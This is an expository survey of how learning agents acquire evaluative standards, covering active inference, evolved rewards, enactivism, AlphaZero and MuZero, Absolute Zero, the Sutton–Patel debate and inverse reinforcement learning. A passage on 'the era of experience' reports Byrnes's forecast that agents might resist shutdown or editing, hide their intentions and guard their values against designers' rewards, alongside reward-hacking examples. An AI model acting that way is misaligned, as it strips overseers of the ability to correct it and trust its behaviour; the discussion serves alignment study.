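Friston replies that surprise depends on the model as well as on the surroundings. A dark room has no variety, but it is very surprising to an animal that does not expect darkness. If a place presents scene s with frequency f(s), and an animal's model m gives that scene the probability p(s|m), the animal's average surprise there is

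−Σ f(s) log₂ p(s|m)

Suppose a meadow has eight equally common scenes, and an animal gives them a total probability of 0.99, split equally, and gives darkness 0.01. Its average surprise is about 3.0 bits in the meadow and 6.6 bits in the dark room, so it should leave the room. A cave animal that gives darkness 0.99 has an average surprise of about 0.01 bits in the room and 9.6 bits in the meadow. Friston notes that some animals are adapted to life in caves.

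This answers the objection, but only by putting the standard into the model. It also requires expectations that resist evidence, because an animal that revised all its beliefs from experience would come to expect darkness after long enough in the room, and would then have no reason to leave. An expectation that resists evidence and produces action until the world matches it functions as a desire.

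Thornton objects that a theory that allows any expectations can accommodate any behaviour. He imagines camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise. One expects to see textures like a chessboard, so it wanders off to a tartan flag in a back room. Another has ordinary human expectations about football and flees when it sees a pink elephant on the pitch. Friston accepts that this is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. He argues that selection narrows the range of expectations, because the robots that persist will be those whose expectations suit their surroundings.

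Clark accepts this answer to the dark room but thinks it leaves much unexplained, because we still need to know how creatures came to have their particular expectations. An untrained network's expectations are random, so avoiding surprise could lead it to the tartan flag, the dark room or anywhere else. Animals get their expectations largely from evolution. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of beliefs that natural selection can build in.

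### How evolution can produce a reward

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world in which agents received no feedback on how well they were doing other than their eventual death. The agents moved among food and predators, reproducing if they ate enough and dying if they starved or got caught.

Each agent inherited two neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into behaviour, and its starting weights gave the agent its instincts. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number. If the number went up after an action, the agent became more likely to repeat the action in similar circumstances, and if it went down, less likely. Learning changed only the action network, while the evaluation network changed only between generations, by mutation and by mixing the parents' genes.

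Suppose an agent's evaluation network gives 0.2 to a distant plant and 0.5 to a near one. The agent will learn to approach plants and will probably eat well. If the network instead gave higher numbers to near predators than to distant ones, the agent would learn to approach predators just as efficiently and would leave few descendants.

Populations that could both learn and evolve were more successful than populations that could do only one. But the inherited evaluations did not always stay accurate. Once agents were born with good instincts, a bad evaluation network did less harm, so selection no longer reliably removed it. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses a similar design, in which each agent inherits a mutated copy of its parent's reward function and dies of hunger or old age.

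The first evaluation networks were random, and nobody chose which would spread. This shows that a designer need not specify what a learner values. It doesn't refute the standard thesis, because each agent had a standard at birth and could not have learned without it. Some evaluation networks become common because the agents that have them leave more descendants, not because anything judges their evaluations to be better.

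An evolved reward need not resemble reproductive success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function as

R* = argmax_R E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function R, F is its fitness over that history, and E averages over the environments it might be born into. They searched for such functions by computer. In one experiment, agents lived in a small grid with two boxes, and fitness counted only the food they ate. When food appeared only in the second half of life, the best reward functions also rewarded agents for opening boxes. An agent whose only reward was for eating would have learned nothing about boxes in the first half. To an observer, the young agents' behaviour would have looked like play.

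### What a genome has room for

Evolution can supply only as much as genes can carry. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in 2019 how far the human genome falls short of a complete wiring plan for the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and it takes about 37 bits to say which neuron a connection leads to. A full list would therefore need nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. (The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, could fit its whole wiring plan into its genome easily.)

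Zador concludes that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain. He argues that animals owe most of their abilities to this innate wiring, which evolution refined over many generations. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth.

Steven Byrnes, who objected that Campolo's free agents depend on their initial evaluation, gives learning a larger role. He thinks about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts with no useful knowledge and learns within a lifetime. Innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, score what the rest of the brain does. They play much the same role as Ackley and Littman's evaluation network.

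Genes cannot wire an innate circuit to the neurons in the cortex that will later represent a child in danger, because which neurons those are depends on what the cortex learns. Byrnes suggests that the innate circuits respond to simple signals, such as a sweet taste or a sudden loud noise, and that other parts of the brain learn to predict these responses. The sight of a cake can then produce some of the reaction to sugar before the first bite. It is harder to explain how simple signals could lead to compassion for a stranger's child. Byrnes has proposed mechanisms, but there is no settled account.

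Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much of the brain's competence is innate, but on either view an animal can come to value far more than its built-in standard covers. A few circuits that respond to taste, pain and company could be enough to start with, if learning extends them in the right directions.

### Standards from staying alive

Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, would object to treating a reward function as the source of evaluation. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) set out the enactivist position in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* and recommend that AI researchers adopt more of it. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. A living thing must constantly rebuild and repair itself or it will fall apart, so things can go well or badly for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for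 it, even though nobody has assigned them reward values.

Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from where its criteria come from. A network that learns from labelled photographs neither evaluates its own behaviour nor has its own criteria. A reinforcement learner evaluates its behaviour over time, including delayed consequences, but uses a reward function that somebody else wrote. Rafiee and Sutton think intrinsic rewards and active inference come closer to giving agents their own criteria, but that no artificial system yet has criteria that arise from its own organisation.

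Enactivists disagree about whether an artificial system could be autonomous. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts a strict view, which ties autonomy to a living metabolism, with a softer one that would accept artificial self-maintenance. *OpenLife* (2026) tries to apply the idea to language-model agents by treating lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that help the agent continue to exist.

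Enactivism contradicts the claim that a standard must come from a designer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects the idea of a goal assigned to a machine, and says that a self-maintaining system's continued existence defines what counts as success or failure. A standard is still needed, and observation and prediction alone do not produce it, because it comes from having a body that can fail. An untrained network on a server has nothing comparable at stake, since its parameters persist unchanged whether its answers are good or bad.

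Survival is also a poor description of what animals value. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, so the salmon's drives serve reproduction even though this destroys its body. An enactivist could count the salmon's whole lineage as the self-maintaining system, but then evolution again provides much of the explanation.

Engineers who tried to build a self-maintaining machine would have to decide what it should maintain. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether this would be its battery charge, its hardware or its learned skills, and leave the question open. The answer matters to everyone near the machine, because a van that counted only damage to itself would brake harder for a concrete post than for a child.

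### How far each case is "by itself"

The table applies the four senses of "by itself" to the agents and animals above.

| | No human examples | No human feedback | No designer's objective | No built-in assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Active-inference agents with written preferences | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ackley and Littman's agents | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
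| Wild animals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ackley and Littman's agents partly qualify as evaluating the world by themselves. Nobody wrote their evaluations, but Ackley and Littman decided what would feed an agent and what would kill it. Wild animals are the only clear case of learners whose standard for evaluation nobody designed. They are also the furthest from untrained, because selection shaped their ancestors' drives for hundreds of millions of years.

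## Learning from reward without human examples

Some game-playing programs start with random parameters, study no human games and become superhuman within about a day. They seem like better evidence than wild animals that an untrained system can learn without human help.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that programs had to learn Go because nobody had managed to write good rules of thumb for it. AlphaGo first learned from a database of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that, after eight hours of training, AlphaZero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. In 100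 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program that relied heavily on human chess knowledge, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which is its forecast of the result. Before each move, a search procedure plays out possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The search ends with its own move probabilities, π. After the game, the rules supply the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, training reduces

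(z − v)² − π · log p

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

At first, the outputs of AlphaZero's network are noise. But near the end of a game the search reaches real checkmates, which the rules score correctly whatever the network outputs. The search therefore chooses better moves there than the network would, and the network is trained to make the same choices. The network can then assess positions a few moves earlier, and so on back towards the opening. After 44 million games, AlphaZero had rediscovered all 12 openings most popular with human players. Human games contain a lot of information about good chess, but a program with enough computing power can get the same information from the rules. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games.

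AlphaZero still started with a good deal:

- The rules. A perfect simulator told the search which moves were legal, what position each would lead to and when the game was over.
- The winning condition, which turned a final position into 1, 0 or −1.
- The search procedure and the learning rule.
- A network whose structure matched the grid of the board, with inputs for details such as castling rights and outputs for the ways pieces can move.
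- Settings that depended on earlier experience. The designers scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, declared very long games of chess drawn, and reused search settings from AlphaGo Zero.

When Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's structured encoding of chess moves with a flat list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost the same. The winning condition mattered much more. If someone swapped the rewards for winning (1) and losing (−1) and left everything else alone, the program would become expert at getting its own king checkmated.

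### Taking away the rules and the learning rule

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that looks ahead using a world model learned from play instead of a simulator. MuZero turns the current position into a set of numbers and calculates a new set for each move it considers. It only needs these numbers to predict the reward, the eventual result and the moves that the search would choose, so they don't have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and also learned 57 Atari games.

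MuZero worked without the rules only when planning, though people often describe it as learning without them. The games it played still followed the rules, and the environment provided the legal moves in each actual position and the result of the game. MuZero soon stopped considering illegal moves in its search because none appeared in the games it trained on.

| Supplied from outside | AlphaGo | AlphaZero | MuZero |
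|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal moves in the actual position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result of each game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search procedure and network structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A machine can also find the learning rule, as Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2025. In a hand-written rule such as the policy gradient, people decide how an agent should change after each experience. Oh and colleagues had a second network determine those changes, and adjusted it so that agents learning from it would earn more reward. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that the resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on Atari games. It also worked in games not used in the search, such as NetHack, and a version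 found using a more varied set of environments did better still. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl*, the project's web page, the rule has agents predict quantities that nobody specified, some of which signal that a large reward is coming.

If a search finds the learning rule, designers don't have to write it themselves. But Oh and colleagues still had to decide how their search would compare rules, and they counted a rule as better if its agents scored higher.

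### When the reward never arrives

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, each step has 50 options of which one is right, and a learner gets a reward only when it finishes the proof. If it picks at random, it succeeds with probability (1/50)²⁰, or about once in 10³⁴ tries. A computer that had made a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 20 million chance of succeeding at least once.

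Until the first success, every reward is 0. The policy gradient multiplies each change to the learner's parameters by the reward, so the parameters stay the same. The learner therefore learns nothing, even if the reward function perfectly describes what the designer wants.

A learner with some idea of which options are promising has a much better chance of finishing a 20-step proof than one that guesses at random. If it gets each step right with probability q, it finishes the proof with probability q²⁰.

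| Chance of getting each step right | Average tries per success |
|---|---|
| 2% (random choice) | 10³⁴ |
| 10% | 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 million |
| 70% | 1,250 |
| 90% | 8 |

With a 70% chance of success at each step, 10,000 tries yield about eight full successes. If learning from these raises the chance per step to 80%, the next full success takes only about 87 tries, so progress speeds up once it has started.

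The difficulty is that partial success earns no reward. If something confirmed each step separately, a random learner would need about 50 tries per step, or 1,000 in all.

A prior can also make a necessary step harder to find. Suppose the learner gives the right option a 70% chance at 19 steps, but only one chance in a million at the remaining step because people hardly ever take it. It will then finish the proof about once in 900 million tries. That is still far better than random choice overall, but at the rare step a random learner has one chance in 50, which makes it 20,000 times more likely to be right. This is a reason to expect human examples to help most where the answer resembles what people have done before.

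Self-play avoids the problem of missing rewards because the opponent is as weak as the learner. When two random networks play Go, one of them wins, so the learner can start learning from the first game. Random chess players often draw, but some of their games end in checkmate. Against Stockfish, a random network would lose every time, and a constant reward of −1 is as uninformative as a constant 0. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the network, so the result of the next game stays uncertain.

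Most tasks have no such opponent. Two random networks given the task of writing a contract will both fail, and choosing a winner would require measuring which output was closer to a contract.

### Absolute Zero

A learner can get something like self-play outside games by setting its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models and short computer programs. The model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The same model also has to work out a missing piece, which can be the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. Python checks the answer.

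The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The reward for proposing a problem depends on s, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one that it gets right in seven of eight earns 0.125. The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. Problems that the solver always or never solves earn nothing, because it would not learn from them.

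The trained models scored an average of 1.8 points higher across mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. They also improved at mathematics while training only on code, and one model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 points on mathematics tests.

The "zero" in the title refers to the practice problems. Every model had already been pretrained on human text and code, and the gains depended on that pretraining. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A coding model that began 3.6 points behind its general-purpose counterpart in mathematics finished 0.7 points ahead.

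An untrained network would learn nothing in the same set-up. Replies that break the required format receive a penalty of −1, and practically every string of random tokens would break it, so the network would have no differences in reward to learn from. *Absolute Zero* is good evidence that a pretrained model can do this kind of training without human problems or human graders, but it gives no evidence that pretraining is unnecessary.

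Python also checks only what it computes. One of the models occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment". A correct answer at the end of such reasoning would still have earned a reward.

### Proof checkers as judges

The proof checker Lean has the same role in AlphaProof that Python has in *Absolute Zero*. Silver and Sutton (2025) say in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with the checker. The human proofs were about a thousandth of the total, but they came at the start, when they were most useful. Lean rejects random text every time, so a network that began with no knowledge of proofs would face the same problem as the random learner with its 20 steps.

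The program Lean checks mathematical proofs written in its formal language, and the result does not depend on whether the model that wrote the proof is confident or whether any person has followed the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the proof, which was in Lean a day after the models found it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, also with versions in Lean.

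In these cases Lean verified finished proofs, while in AlphaProof its results also served as the training reward. Either way, Lean establishes only that a proof proves a particular formal statement. Mathematicians posed these questions long before any model answered them, and someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

### Sutton and Patel

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued about whether training on human text is a sensible place to start. Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a good prior, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience.

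Sutton answered that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and that nothing in the way a language model learns defines the right thing for it to say. Without a goal, Sutton said, "there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse." Patel proposed that predicting the next token was the goal. Sutton disagreed, saying that a goal has to involve changing the world and that predicting tokens does not influence them.

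Patel returned to the question in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. By then, developers had used rewards to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote whole working applications. He argued that rewards could not have produced these models from scratch, because the training needed a reasonable prior from human data to start.

Sutton and Patel are answering different questions. Sutton defends a version of the standard thesis, while Patel's point belongs with the prediction thesis, because it concerns what a learner must already assume before rewards can teach it much. Both can be right. For example, once a proof checker defines which answers are correct, a model of human text can serve as a prior about correct answers. Sutton nearly says this when he remarks that where there is a reward, people can provide knowledge and the agent can then check it.

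Sutton and Patel also each overstate the case. Text prediction does have a ground truth, which is the token that comes next. Sutton's main objection is that this truth is about what people write and doesn't settle what the model ought to say. Patel calls imitation a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token, but he overlooks the difference between a target, which gives the model the correct answer, and a score, which only rates the answer it gave.

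Patel also pressed Sutton on rare rewards, using the example of a founder who works on a start-up for ten years before selling it. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns to forecast its future reward and treats a rise in the forecast as a success. Taking an opponent's piece in chess raises the forecast of winning, and this immediately reinforces the move. In the simplest version, after moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent changes its forecast V by

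V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

where α sets the size of the step. This is a good way to spread credit for a reward over the steps that led to it. It cannot replace the first reward. If all the forecasts start at zero and every r is zero, the bracket is zero too, and the agent learns nothing. Sutton adds that an agent also learns a model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as a small part. That would help it plan towards a reward, but only after it had some idea of where the reward was.

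Their remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns the long run. Sutton thinks researchers who build on human knowledge become locked into it and then lose to methods that rely on experience and computing power. Patel replies that AlphaGo was superhuman despite training on human games, and that with enough scale such data stop helping much but do no harm. AlphaZero supports Sutton's view for board games, while the arithmetic supports Patel's for tasks where random behaviour almost never earns a reward. Rewards alone might still be enough for those tasks, since a long enough series of easier ones might lead a random network up to them. Evolution did something similar across an entire planet over billions of years.

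### The era of experience

Sutton had already set out an alternative with David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that agents should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They concede that earlier agents of this type never moved from simulations with a precise reward to open-ended problems with many unclear rewards. To make that move possible, they propose "grounded rewards".

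When an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, Silver and Sutton call the rating a prejudgement. If somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded, although it still comes from a person. Silver and Sutton think prejudgement limits an agent to ideas that its raters can already appreciate. They point out that an agent could use many other signals from the world, such as exam results, profits, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels.

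A carbon dioxide reading doesn't determine whether the level should go up or down, so it isn't a standard by itself. Silver and Sutton let the user decide that. Someone might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would later adjust that network based on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton thus accept the standard thesis and try to guide a lot of learning with a small amount of human input.

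Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of agents like these, but in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* he argues that the plan for controlling them would fail. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, an agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise without end. Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward when they see it going wrong, though they admit there is no guarantee. Byrnes thinks this works only until agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction. From then on, an agent would treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions to avoid it.

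Byrnes raises another objection that would apply even to a flawless reward. An agent of this type chooses its plans by what it has learned to value, and receives the reward only afterwards. People refuse addictive drugs that their brains would reward, and some take medicines that block the reward. An AI might similarly protect its learned values from the rewards its designers send.

The first problem is familiar. Byrnes gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by spinning in circles while on fire. The claim about hidden intentions is a forecast that depends on how well future agents plan. But the paint shaker example alone shows that it is easier to supply a standard than to supply the intended one.

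He also thinks an agent loses something by not starting from human text. Pretraining turns what people write directly into how the model behaves, including much ordinary decency. An agent that only watches people would learn what they want without wanting it too, like the controller that worked out its technician's wishes.

In the later essay *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that designers write reward functions in code, not natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward network partly avoids this constraint because it would take the user's words as input. But the network would have to learn what "improve my fitness" means, and the obvious way to teach it is to train it on human text.

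Both men have since founded companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes him comparing human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-learning systems to a renewable source. Patel uses the same comparison to defend human data, arguing that nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

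Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Junhyuk Oh has joined to run its reinforcement learning. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have started Oak Lab, which wants agents to keep learning from their own experience. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. None of these accounts describes a system that either company has trained, so the disagreement with Patel has not changed since 2025.

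## What a learner needs before human feedback is informative

Silver and Sutton want users' reports of satisfaction to correct an agent's reward. The uptake thesis holds that such reports are useless until the learner can interpret them. But punishment changes Turing's child machine whether or not it understands anything, so a more careful version of the thesis states what the learner or its wiring must already contain before feedback can change the learner in the way the person intends.

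### Five requirements

Suppose a person teaches a robot which toys to fetch by saying "good" when it brings the right kind. There are five things the robot needs:

1. Perception of the feedback and of what it is about. If the person says "good" after the robot has put one toy down and picked up another, the robot may credit the wrong toy.
2. Hypotheses that include what the person means. If the person wants blue toys and the robot's camera is black-and-white, no amount of praise will teach it "blue".
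3. A human model, meaning assumptions about how people's feedback depends on what they want and believe. Some people say "good" to everything out of politeness.
4. Behaviour varied enough to compare. If the robot always fetches the same toy, the person's answers can't show which of its features matter.
5. A built-in tendency to change in response. Like Yudkowsky's mind that knows what is "fuzzle" and does nothing about it, the robot could work out exactly what the person wants and carry on as before.

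An engineer can meet several of these requirements without giving the robot any understanding. A button that sends a reward to the learning rule meets the first and the last. It also includes a crude model of people, because treating every press as a reward means assuming that people press the button when they are pleased.

### A blue ball and a blue cube

Suppose the robot has narrowed the person's goal down to two possibilities, blue things or round things, and gives each a probability of 0.5. When it fetches item a and the person says "good", Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal g:

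P(g | "good", a) = P("good" | a, g) P(g) / Σ P("good" | a, g′) P(g′)

The sum is over every goal g′ the robot considers. The human model is P("good" | a, g), the probability that a person who wants g would call item a "good".

The robot first fetches a blue ball, and the person says "good". People who want blue things and people who want round things are equally likely to say this, so the praise, though sincere, gives the robot no information about which goal the person has, and the probability of "blue" stays at 0.5.

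It then fetches a blue cube, and the person says "good" again. What it learns now depends on its human model.

| The robot assumes that the person is | Chance of "good" for a wanted item | Chance of "good" for an unwanted item | Probability of "blue" after the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contrary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When a robot has the wrong model of the person teaching it, more feedback does more harm. If the person reliably praises what they want, but the robot assumes they tend to praise the opposite, praise for a second blue cube lowers the robot's probability that the person wants blue from 0.1 to about 0.01.

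A robot that is unsure whether the person is reliable can sometimes learn about the person and the goal together. Suppose it starts out considering the person equally likely to be reliable or contrary. The blue ball suits both goals, so praise for it raises the probability that the person is reliable to 0.9. Praise for the blue cube then raises the probability that the goal is "blue" to 0.82. Without the earlier praise for the ball, praise for the cube would have left the probability of "blue" at 0.5.

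But this works only because the robot assumes the person wants either blue things or round things. If it also allows for people who want to avoid blue things, no amount of further feedback can tell it whether it is dealing with a reliable person who wants blue things or a contrary person who wants to avoid them, because both react the same way to every item in the house.

An ordinary reinforcement learner does none of these calculations. If an engineer connects the word "good" to its reward, it will fetch more blue cubes, just as it would if it had assumed the person was reliable. The learner therefore doesn't have to understand the feedback, but something other than the word itself has to determine whether "good" counts for or against blue cubes.

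### "Gavagai" and the Dalmatian

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a similar problem about language in 1960. In his example, a linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

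*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives a version of this problem in which a child hears an adult use the word "dog" for Max, a Dalmatian. "Dog" might mean all dogs, all spotted things, the front half of a dog, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Like Goodman's "grue", it might even mean dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later. Yet children of two or three often get a word roughly right from a few examples, without anyone telling them what it doesn't cover.

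Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with a strong prior and an assumption about the speaker. The prior gives weight only to categories in a family tree of kinds, such as Dalmatians, dogs and animals. The assumption is that the speaker's examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. If a meaning h covers size(h) things, the probability of n particular examples is then

P(examples | h) = (1/size(h))ⁿ

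provided that h covers them all. Small categories therefore gain on large ones as consistent examples accumulate.

Suppose a child knows 20 dogs, five of them Dalmatians, and starts out thinking "dog" is ten times as likely as "Dalmatian" to be the meaning of a new word, "fep". Hearing one Dalmatian called a fep multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 4, but "dog" is still more likely, with a probability of 0.71. Hearing four Dalmatians called feps multiplies the odds by 4⁴ = 256, which raises the probability of "Dalmatian" to 0.96. All four examples are consistent with "dog", but it would be a suspicious coincidence if a word for all dogs were used four times and only for Dalmatians.

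Without the prior, the same reasoning would be useless. If every possible set of things started with equal probability, the best hypothesis would always be the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples so far. The child would conclude that "fep" means those four dogs and no others.

The assumption about the speaker matters just as much. If the adult is naming the animals at a Dalmatian breeder's, four Dalmatians in a row are to be expected, so the child should not narrow the word's meaning. Children do seem to pay attention to speakers. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment in which an adult looked into a bucket and said "Look, a fep!" while the child was looking at something else. By 18 months, children took the word to refer to the object in the bucket. In another experiment, an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one action and said "Oops!", then did a second and said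 "There!" Children concluded that "glipping" was the second action.

Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008), in *Using speakers' referential intentions*, built a model that infers what a speaker is trying to communicate and what the words mean at the same time. It performed competitively on recordings of mothers talking to their children. It is less certain that children calculate this way. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children*, dispute Xu and Tenenbaum's account of how children use suspicious coincidences. A different mechanism would still have to favour some meanings over others, because the examples fit many possible meanings. This preference need not be innate. Xu and Tenenbaum allow for priors that children acquire, including from words they already know, so earlier feedback can make later feedback more informative.

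### Many goals behind one behaviour

A robot could learn by watching what people do instead of relying on praise. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) studies the case in which the behaviour is optimal. Even then, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so any behaviour fits the trivial answer that the person wants nothing.

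According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell's remedy was to look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. This rule for choosing among candidate rewards excludes the zero reward, but the rule does not come from the behaviour itself. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Their solution also requires an assumption about the agent, that its choices include a particular kind of randomness.

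People's mistakes make it harder to infer their goals from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function that represents the person's goals and p is the planner that turns those goals into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

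Ana sets her alarm for six every night and presses the snooze button every morning until seven. A friend would say that she wants to get up at six and gives in to sleepiness. Three other combinations of what she wants and how she acts on it would produce exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Sets the alarm and presses snooze, whatever the goal | Nothing: every action is worth 0 |
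| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Setting the alarm at night and pressing snooze in the morning are worth 1, and anything else 0 |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Setting the alarm at night and pressing snooze in the morning are worth −1, and anything else 0 |

Watching Ana for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict what she would do in every situation, and all three pairs fit those predictions.

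Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, as with the technician who always cooled the chamber. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that any pair (p, R) contains a full description of the behaviour, since running p on R produces it, so the simplest pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each pair in the table is such a description plus a short rule, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be.

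The friend's account is probably longer than the pairs in the table, because it would have to specify how strong Ana's sleepiness is, when she resists it, and which of her other habits are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of people's errors would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the friend's account is 20 bits longer than a pair in the table, a prior that halves the weight with each extra bit makes it about a million times less probable. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough for a proof.

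Another part of their argument does not need the conjecture. Take the friend's account, reverse the goal, and have the planner reverse whatever goal it receives before acting. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, but now Ana wants to stay in bed and fails at it every night when she sets the alarm. Adding two minus signs takes hardly any extra code. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot separate a person's goals from their exact opposites. (As with the Solomonoff prior, the length of a description depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which operations like negation are short.)

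### Why people manage anyway

People work out what others want all the time, and they mostly agree about it. They would find it strange if a friend said that Ana was trying to stay in bed. So it seems possible to infer preferences from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong has since suggested that they come from evolution. People have similar mental machinery for empathy, so two observers reach similar conclusions about Ana, and she reaches much the same conclusion about herself. On this view the objection and the theorem are both right, since people can infer preferences from behaviour using assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply.

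Armstrong adds that this machinery works well only in familiar situations and varies somewhat between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. Programmers also build their own interpretations of people into their systems, often without noticing. For example, to train a clickbait detector, they choose headlines that people click on but, in the programmers' own judgement, don't really want to read.

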